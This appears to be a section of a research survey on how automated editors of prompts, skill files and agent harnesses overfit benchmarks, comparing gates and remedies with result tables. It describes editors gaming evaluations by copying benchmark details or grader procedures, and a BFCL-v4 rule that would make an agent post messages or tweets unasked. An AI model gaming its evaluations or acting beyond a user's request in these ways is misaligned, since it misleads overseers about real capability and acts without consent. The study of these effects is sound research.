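Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, obtained tighter bounds by telling the language model what the prompt is for before it assigns the probabilities. They used a slightly different formula and a yes-or-no task, recognizing hate speech in online comments, with 150 to 300 examples:

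| How they chose the prompt | Text the model read first | Training error | Test error | 90% bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | Description of the task | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| For the lowest bound | None | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
| For the lowest bound | Description of the task | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |
| For the lowest bound | Text fitted to earlier prompts | 13.3% | 10.4% | 70% |

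The prompt with the best error bound was "Is this hate speech?" Its bound was 47%, far above its test error of 11.2%, though a bound below 50% is unusual with so little data. Madras and colleagues say that the bounds in earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues came within a few points of the true error, but with thousands of examples.

The prompt chosen for accuracy alone was much longer and did best in training, yet two of the prompts chosen for their bounds did better on the test. This fits the idea that plain wording limits overfitting, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap. In the last row, the text the model read first came from prompts found in an earlier run. The theorem applies only if the examples used to find those prompts are separate from the ones used to measure the training error, and the paper does not describe such a separation.

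### How RRSI limits repeated use of the same tasks

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, apply some of these ideas to a loop that edits a whole harness. They cite Dwork and colleagues and treat every evaluation as another look at the same limited set of tasks. Their method restricts both the edits and the gate:

- The editor can combine three or four changes in the first rounds but only one at the end, which makes it clearer what caused a gain.
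- It reads a record of earlier edits and their results, so that it doesn't test a failed idea again.
- Before any scoring, a critic, which runs on the same model as the editor, reads the changed lines and rejects task names, answers and other benchmark details.
- The gate uses a noise band, which Xia and colleagues estimate by scoring the unchanged harness repeatedly. A new version can't fall below the best score so far by more than this band.
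- A gain larger than the band justifies some extra tokens per attempt. A smaller one counts for little, so such an edit normally has to save tokens or add a new kind of component.

In the coding experiment, the band was three passes out of 178 attempts. One early edit gained exactly three passes and used 26% more tokens, so the gate rejected it.

For office work, they edited the harness with 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. They then tested it on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three different benchmarks:

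| Harness | Tasks used for editing | Held-out Harvey LAB tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained least on the tasks used for editing and most on the other benchmarks. But on the held-out Harvey LAB tasks, all the edited harnesses finished within 0.7 points of each other. Reusing the 120 tasks therefore did little visible harm to performance on new tasks of the same kind. RRSI did better on other benchmarks mainly because it avoided habits specific to Harvey LAB. TTHE's harness had grown to about 8,500 words of instructions, including two blocks that apply only to documents with tracked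 changes. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word procedure that restated how Harvey LAB grades its tasks. RRSI kept four of 32 edits, and those four make the agent recheck its finished document for gaps.

The restrictions on editing and on acceptance both seem to matter. The average on the other benchmarks was 41.9 without the editing restrictions and 41.0 without the acceptance restrictions. RRSI's harness also used 2.4 million tokens per attempt, compared with 3.8 million without any restrictions and 1.6 million for the original harness.

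Xia and colleagues checked their results more thoroughly than most groups in this field. They resampled the tasks in pairs to estimate uncertainty, and the 95% intervals for RRSI's gains were all above zero. They also repeated the whole search, and the second run averaged 43.7 on the three other benchmarks.

RRSI has no formal guarantee like those of Thresholdout or the Ladder. Its editor receives the score of every edit, including rejected ones, which gives it much more information than a series of yes-or-no decisions would. The noise band reflects only the model's randomness on a fixed set of tasks and does not account for picking the best of many edits.

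### Can a short text overfit?

Some researchers argue that prompts generalize well because they are short and natural, which leaves little room to memorize a training set. The bound supports this when the prompt is a sentence or two long and there are a thousand examples. Skill files are longer and their task sets are much smaller, so the observed losses on test tasks don't contradict their argument.

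With 40 training tasks, the bound would allow a gap of 27 points even if an editor could only pick one of 20 files written in advance. EvoSkill's gain on SpreadsheetBench was 15 points smaller in testing than in training. That difference is within the bound, so it could have arisen without any copied text.

Small repairs may cause little overfitting in practice. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compares skills' pass rates on inputs that the repair process could see and on hidden inputs. Skills that needed no repair passed 96.4% of the visible inputs and 91.0% of the hidden ones. Skills that needed three rounds of repair passed 92.8% and 85.4%. The gap was only 2 points wider for these skills (7.4 points, up from 5.4), and they were probably harder cases to begin with. They also made up just 2.2% of the 300 episodes, or about seven.

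Even a short instruction can fit the whole benchmark, as the one-sentence multiple-choice tip in Shi and colleagues' LiveMath file does. Like retention, the bound can't detect such a rule, even with unlimited tasks.

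## Which changes to the editing procedure keep a skill general?

The best-supported change is to run the agent with each proposed edit and keep the edit only if the overall score rises. Other remedies limit the size of edits, count broken tasks, penalize narrow text, or replace the reusable file with a guide to writing new ones. The evidence for these is weaker because researchers have mostly tested them as parts of larger systems.

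### Small edits and a validation gate

SkillOpt's editor normally changes a few passages at a time instead of rewriting the file. Yang and colleagues describe each step as follows:

1. The task model attempts 40 training tasks with the current file.
2. The editor reads failures and successes separately, eight rollouts at a time, and proposes text to add, replace or delete.
3. It merges the proposals. It may drop a change that only one group of rollouts supports if the change looks specific to a task.
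4. It ranks the remaining changes, partly by how general they are, and applies at most four. The limit falls to two during the run.
5. The agent attempts the validation tasks with the new file. The gate requires a higher score, so a tie means rejection.

During each pass through the training tasks, the editor also has a record of which edits the gate rejected and how much they lowered the score. From the second pass on, it compares results on the same 20 training tasks under the previous file and the current one, then writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the file that ordinary edits can't change. It also keeps notes, which the task model never receives, on which kinds of edit tend to help.

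Yang and colleagues removed these parts in turn, with GPT-5.5 as both task model and editor. The table shows test scores:

| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SkillOpt | 87.1% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| No limit on the number of changes | 84.6% | 75.7% | 57.3% |
| No memory of rejected edits | 85.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| No notes for the editor | 85.1% | 75.7% | 58.1% |
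| No notes and no long-term advice | 86.3% | 55.0% | 59.7% |

Only the drop from 75.7% to 55.0% on SpreadsheetBench is clearly larger than chance would produce. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 280 tasks, and at that size the drop is more than five standard errors. No other drop from the full version reaches two standard errors. Removing any part lowered every score, but all the comparisons use the same run of the full version, so if that run scored high by luck, every part would look useful.

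A separate experiment on the edit limit suggests that chance affects these scores. With the usual limit of four changes, SkillOpt scored 56.5% on LiveMath, lower than every version in the table. On SpreadsheetBench, limits of 4 and 16 changes both gave 78.2%. Some limit may help, but these results give little reason to prefer a very small one.

None of these experiments removes the gate. The gate was strict, since the final file for each of six benchmarks came from one to four accepted updates. On LiveMath, a single accepted update produced the whole gain. The representative rule in the LiveMath file is to prefer a justified stronger result over true but weaker ones, which is the multiple-choice tip again.

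The editing runs used 21 million to 214 million tokens per benchmark. Afterwards, the agent needs no extra model calls, but it has more text to read. The spreadsheet file, for example, grew from 224 to 1,995 tokens.

### How much of SkillOpt is necessary?

Shen, Li and Zhang (2026), in *SkillOpt-Lite*, first tried removing almost every part of the editing procedure, including the gate. They had GPT-5.4-nano attempt one batch of training tasks and saved each rollout as a text file. GitHub Copilot, working as a coding agent, then searched these files for common failures and edited the skill directly.

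On LiveMath and DocVQA, the resulting skills beat those SkillOpt produced in four passes through the training tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, the edited skill did worse than the file it started from. A developer without a gate would have had no warning of this, though one harmful edit isn't enough to tell how often ungated editing fails.

The finished method, SkillOpt-Lite, therefore keeps the gate and the instruction to make small changes based on recurring failures. It drops the separate reading of small groups of rollouts, the schedule for the edit limit, the memory of rejected edits and the long-term advice.

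Shen and colleagues compared SkillOpt-Lite with SkillOpt using five models on six benchmarks. SkillOpt-Lite scored higher in 23 of the 30 comparisons, tied in three and scored lower in four. It averaged 69.7% on SpreadsheetBench, against 57.1% for SkillOpt.

This seems to contradict SkillOpt's own experiments, in which removing the long-term advice lowered the spreadsheet score by about 20 points. But SkillOpt-Lite's editor is a coding agent that can open any rollout and look for lasting problems itself, while SkillOpt's editor reads the rollouts in fixed groups. The advice may make up for that limitation.

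Even a simple gate needs enough validation tasks. LiveMath and OfficeQA originally had only 10 to 20, and Shen and colleagues found the scores too variable, so they doubled the validation share from 10% to 20% of the tasks and reduced the test share.

Some failures are easier to fix outside the skill file. When Shen and colleagues let the editor change the harness too, it gave some models a larger preview of each spreadsheet and a step for checking the final output. For models that repeated the same failed action, it added a retry with less reasoning. These changes contain no details of particular tasks. GPT-5.4-nano's spreadsheet score rose from 66.2% to 77.6%. An editor that can change only the skill file has to work around such failures with written instructions.

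### Gates that count broken tasks

A higher score can hide regressions. Let $R$ be the number of repairs, $B$ the number of regressions and $n$ the number of tasks the gate uses. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, SkillOpt accepts an edit when $R > B$. Lin and colleagues' SkillBoost adds a limit on the share of tasks that an edit may break:

$$R > B \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{B}{n} < \varepsilon$$

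Piao and colleagues' method, GSO, counts each regression twice and requires

$$R - 2B > 0$$

Suppose a skill file passes 8 of 20 validation tasks, and an edit repairs five and breaks three. The new file passes 10.

| Gate | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | 10 is more than 8 | Accept |
| SkillBoost | 5 is more than 3, and the edit breaks 15% of the tasks | Accept if $\varepsilon$ is above 15% |
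| GSO | 5 − 2 × 3 = −1 | Reject |

Lin and colleagues' list of settings has no value for $\varepsilon$, so SkillBoost's decision in this example is unknown.

Piao and colleagues argue that a user is worse off with a skill that breaks tasks it used to solve than with one that stays the same. They chose the factor of two before their reported runs. The rule also rejects some useless edits that score well by luck. If a useless edit changes eight results at random, SkillOpt's gate accepts it if at least five are repairs, which has a 36% chance. GSO's rule requires at least six, which has a 14% chance. But when only one result changes, both gates accept a useless edit half the time. The stricter rule also rejects some edits that would have helped overall.

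Counting regressions is not enough to prevent overfitting. SkillGen also subtracts the number of regressions from the number of repairs, but in Piao and colleagues' comparison its SpreadsheetBench file gained 12.5 points on the training tasks and only 5 on the test tasks.

Lin and colleagues tested their gate by replacing it with a weaker check. The loop then accepted whichever edit fixed the most failed tasks, without rerunning the tasks that the agent already passed.

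| Model and benchmark | Failed tasks only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, BFCL-v4 | 37.7% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SpreadsheetBench | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6, BFCL-v4 | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6, SpreadsheetBench | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, BFCL-v4 | 36.3% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SpreadsheetBench | 67.5% | 80.0% |

The full gate did better every time. In one spreadsheet run with Kimi-K2.6, an edit that expanded a rule from 87 lines to 150 repaired 20 tasks but broke 23. A check on the failed tasks alone would have shown only the 20 repairs. But an ordinary score gate would also have rejected this edit, so the experiment supports testing on all the tasks but not adding the extra limit $\varepsilon$.

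### What else SkillBoost changes

SkillBoost also has the editor look for the first wrong step in each failed rollout before making an edit. The editor then groups failures only if one change could plausibly fix them all. It sets aside failures that seem due to the limits of the model's ability, so that it doesn't keep adding rules for them.

Next it writes four candidates, some with narrow changes and some with broader ones. The agent tries all four on the failed tasks, then the best two on the full set. In one set of results, going from one candidate to four raised the test score from 61.1% to 77.9% on SpreadsheetBench and from 74.9% to 82.0% on ALFWorld. Going to eight added only 2.5 and 1.1 points more and used nearly twice as many tokens. Choosing among more candidates makes it more likely that the chosen edit scored well by chance, but here the benefit of having better edits to choose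 from was larger.

An accepted edit for LiveMath illustrates the method. The human-written starting file included an instruction to prefer the strongest statement that the hypotheses support. Qwen-3.7-max tended to look for the strongest statement and neglect whether the hypotheses supported it, so it chose options that needed extra assumptions. It also often answered without reasoning. Over two versions of the file, edits added instructions to reason first and to reject options that were too strong or too weak. The first of these edits repaired six of the 35 training tasks and broke one, raising the number of passes from 8 to 13.

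SkillOpt's editor wrote nearly the opposite rule for the same benchmark, and that rule also raised the score. Both rules tell an agent how to choose between multiple-choice options, and their value seems to depend on which mistakes the model already makes.

The gate in the LiveMath example used the same 35 tasks the editor had learned from. It could catch an edit that broke one of those tasks, but not an edit that would fail only on new tasks. When Lin and colleagues removed one part of the diagnosis and kept the gate, Kimi-K2.6 scored 53.8% on ALFWorld, below the 63.0% it scored with the human-written starting file. The gap could be partly chance, but this kind of gate can't guarantee an improvement on unseen tasks.

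SkillBoost's gap between training and test scores averaged close to zero, but its files for BFCL-v4 contain rules that suit the benchmark better than they suit a user. One accepted version listed functions that the agent must call whenever a request involves their subject, including `send_message` and `post_tweet`. An agent that followed this rule could publish a post nobody had asked for. The next version dropped the rule but told the agent never to log in automatically, although an earlier version had required a login before sending messages.

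### Penalties on narrow or growing text

TextReg, the method that Fu and colleagues developed for prompts, tries to catch narrow rules while the editor is writing them. Its target is distributional overfitting. If $L_{\text{train}}(p)$ is the error of prompt $p$ on the training data and $L_{D'}(p)$ is its error on a different kind of data $D'$, the gap is

$$\Delta(p; D') = L_{D'}(p) - L_{\text{train}}(p)$$

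Distributional overfitting occurs when editing lowers the training error but increases this gap. It differs from skill overfitting because $D'$ can contain harder or altered tasks. A prompt may do well on unseen questions from the same benchmark and still fail on these tasks.

TextReg has three stages. First, a language model sorts each suggested correction into a general rule, a patch for a particular case, or a change of style, based on how closely the suggestion depends on the current examples and how often similar suggestions came up before. TextReg keeps only the general rules and rewrites them concisely.

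The second stage checks the editor's latest rewrite. If the prompt has grown by more than a set percentage of its previous length in tokens, TextReg adds an instruction to shorten it. A language model also compares the two versions and, if it judges that the rules have become narrower, tells the editor to broaden the wording or remove special cases. For example, if a prompt grows from 200 tokens to 260 and this 30% increase exceeds the limit, but the model judges the new text to be broad, the editor is told only to shorten it.

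In the third stage, the editor combines these instructions with the corrections from the first stage. The corrections determine what has to change, and the penalties affect only how the editor writes the changes.

On tasks that differ from the training data, Fu and colleagues report best-case accuracy gains of 11.8% over TextGrad and 16.5% over REVOLVE, two other methods that rewrite prompts from written feedback. The experiments used reasoning prompts, while a skill file may need long commands and code. A length penalty could encourage an editor to cut such material unless the training tasks show that it is necessary. Each round also requires extra model calls to sort the feedback and compare versions.

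Length by itself is a poor measure of overfitting. Lin and colleagues attribute part of SkillOpt's overfitting to its growing files, and they found its largest average gap on LiveMath. But in Yang and colleagues' runs, the LiveMath file was the shortest of the six, at 379 tokens, and the much longer spreadsheet file came with a larger test gain.

Preferring recurring rules also has limits. It filters out a lesson about one protein, but it would keep the LiveMath tip, which looks general because it recurs throughout the benchmark.

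### More varied tasks

Training on several benchmarks at once, as in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, might remove instructions that suit only one of them. For example, an instruction to create a summary file for every task would probably break tasks from the other benchmarks, so a gate that included those tasks could reject it.

The editing procedure could still keep a rule with a narrow condition. The LiveMath tip applies only to multiple-choice questions about theorems, so it would raise the LiveMath score, and therefore the combined score, without affecting spreadsheet tasks.

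A gate can deal with this by requiring gains in several groups of tasks. For HealthBench, Piao and colleagues accept an edit only if the average score rises overall and in at least three of the five medical specialties in the validation set. No specialty's average may fall by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regression that affects safety carries an extra penalty. This requirement would reject any edit that helps with only one specialty, even a correct procedure that only that specialty needs, so it makes most sense for a file meant to serve all the groups equally.

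### Instructing or training the editor

The easiest remedy is to instruct the editor to write general rules. Yang and colleagues' prompt for analysing failures includes the instruction "do not hardcode task-specific values", and another prompt includes an instruction to favour general principles when ranking changes. The sample rules they print from the final files don't name any question, file or person. Such instructions can fail, as they did with Shi and colleagues' editor.

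SkillOpt's notes let the editor learn from its mistakes without changing its weights. They record, for example, which edits were too vague or too brittle and how specific a rule should be. Removing only the notes lowered the three test scores by 1.8 to 3.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Another approach is to train the editor's weights. Skill-R1's trained editor did better than the untrained one but still copied, and it was rewarded on the questions it had just read. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* uses an objective that rewards the editor for results on tasks it hasn't seen, so copying would help it less.

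### Keep a guide and write a fresh skill for each task

Piao and colleagues' GSO keeps only a six-part guide to writing skills, rather than a permanent skill file. The guide covers how to read a task, choose tools, write a procedure, check the result, find the cause of a failure and repair the output.

For a new task, the language model reads the guide and the task's files and writes a skill for that task alone. The agent follows the skill, checks the result and may make one repair. Then GSO deletes the skill. One such skill, for translating DNA sequences into protein sequences in R, specified the exact input and output object types and included a step to reload the saved result as a check. These details would be a problem in a permanent file, but here they come from the task the agent is working on.

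GSO edits the guide during training. When a task fails, the model finds the first step that went wrong and decides which of the guide's six parts should have prevented it. It rewrites only that part. The gate then compares the old and new guides on the validation tasks.

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best existing method | GSO | GSO's lead | GSO's training gain | GSO's test gain |
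|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.0% | 47.5% | 22.5 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| RBioBench Clinical | 64.7% | 76.5% | 11.8 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| RBioBench Omics | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 | 5.0 | 17.4 |
| SciVisAgentBench | 61.4% | 70.0% | 8.6 | −5.0 | 11.7 |
| HealthBench | 32.4% | 36.7% | 4.3 | 18.0 | 12.8 |

The last two columns compare GSO with the agent that has no skill. In five of the six rows, GSO gained more on the test tasks than on the training tasks. GSO writes a fresh skill for each training task too, so the absence of copied details could explain equal gains on the two sets, but not a much larger gain on the test tasks. On SciVisAgentBench, GSO scored below the agent with no skill on the training and validation tasks, but 11.7 points above it on the 20 test tasks. With test sets this small, chance probably inflated some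 of GSO's leads.

GSO's lead also includes the effect of an extra model call and a repair, which the other methods don't get. A repair without access to the verifier may not help much. In the Terminal-Bench comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, repeated refinement without unit tests raised the average by only about one point. But that comparison used stronger models on a different benchmark, and Qwen3-Coder-480B may benefit more from a second try on a spreadsheet.

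Piao and colleagues wrote the starting guide themselves, and it already told the model not to turn task identifiers, literal answers or exceptions for one task into reusable rules. They report no scores for this guide before training, so the automatic edits may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. Running the starting and final guides on the same tasks, each with and without the repair, would separate the effect of the edits from that of the repair.

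GSO also gives up some benefits of a permanent file. Nobody can review the instructions before the agent uses them, because they don't exist until the task arrives. Each task requires an extra call. A tested script, such as `join.py` in the invented table-joining skill, would have to be supplied separately or written again. However, a mistake in a temporary skill affects only one task.

### Which remedies have separate tests?

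| Remedy | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Testing each edit on all the gate's tasks | SkillBoost did worse without it in six of six comparisons |
| SkillOpt's edit limit, records and long-term advice | Separate removals on three benchmarks, with one drop clearly beyond chance |
| SkillBoost's diagnosis and multiple candidates | Separate tests, with better results for the full diagnosis and for more candidates |
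| An edit history for the editor | Shi and colleagues removed it, with clear losses on two of five benchmarks |
| Training the editor | Skill-R1 compared trained and untrained editors in the same loop, but on the training questions |
| SkillBoost's limit on regressions and GSO's double weight for them | None |
| TextReg's penalties | The reported lead over other methods is for the whole system |
| A fresh skill for each task | None; the results are for GSO as a whole |
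| SkillEvolver's auditor | None |

SkillOpt and SkillBoost both include experiments that remove parts of the editing procedure, but they give test scores for these experiments without the matching training scores. The experiments can therefore show that a part leads to a better skill file, but not whether the file keeps a larger share of its training gain on new tasks.
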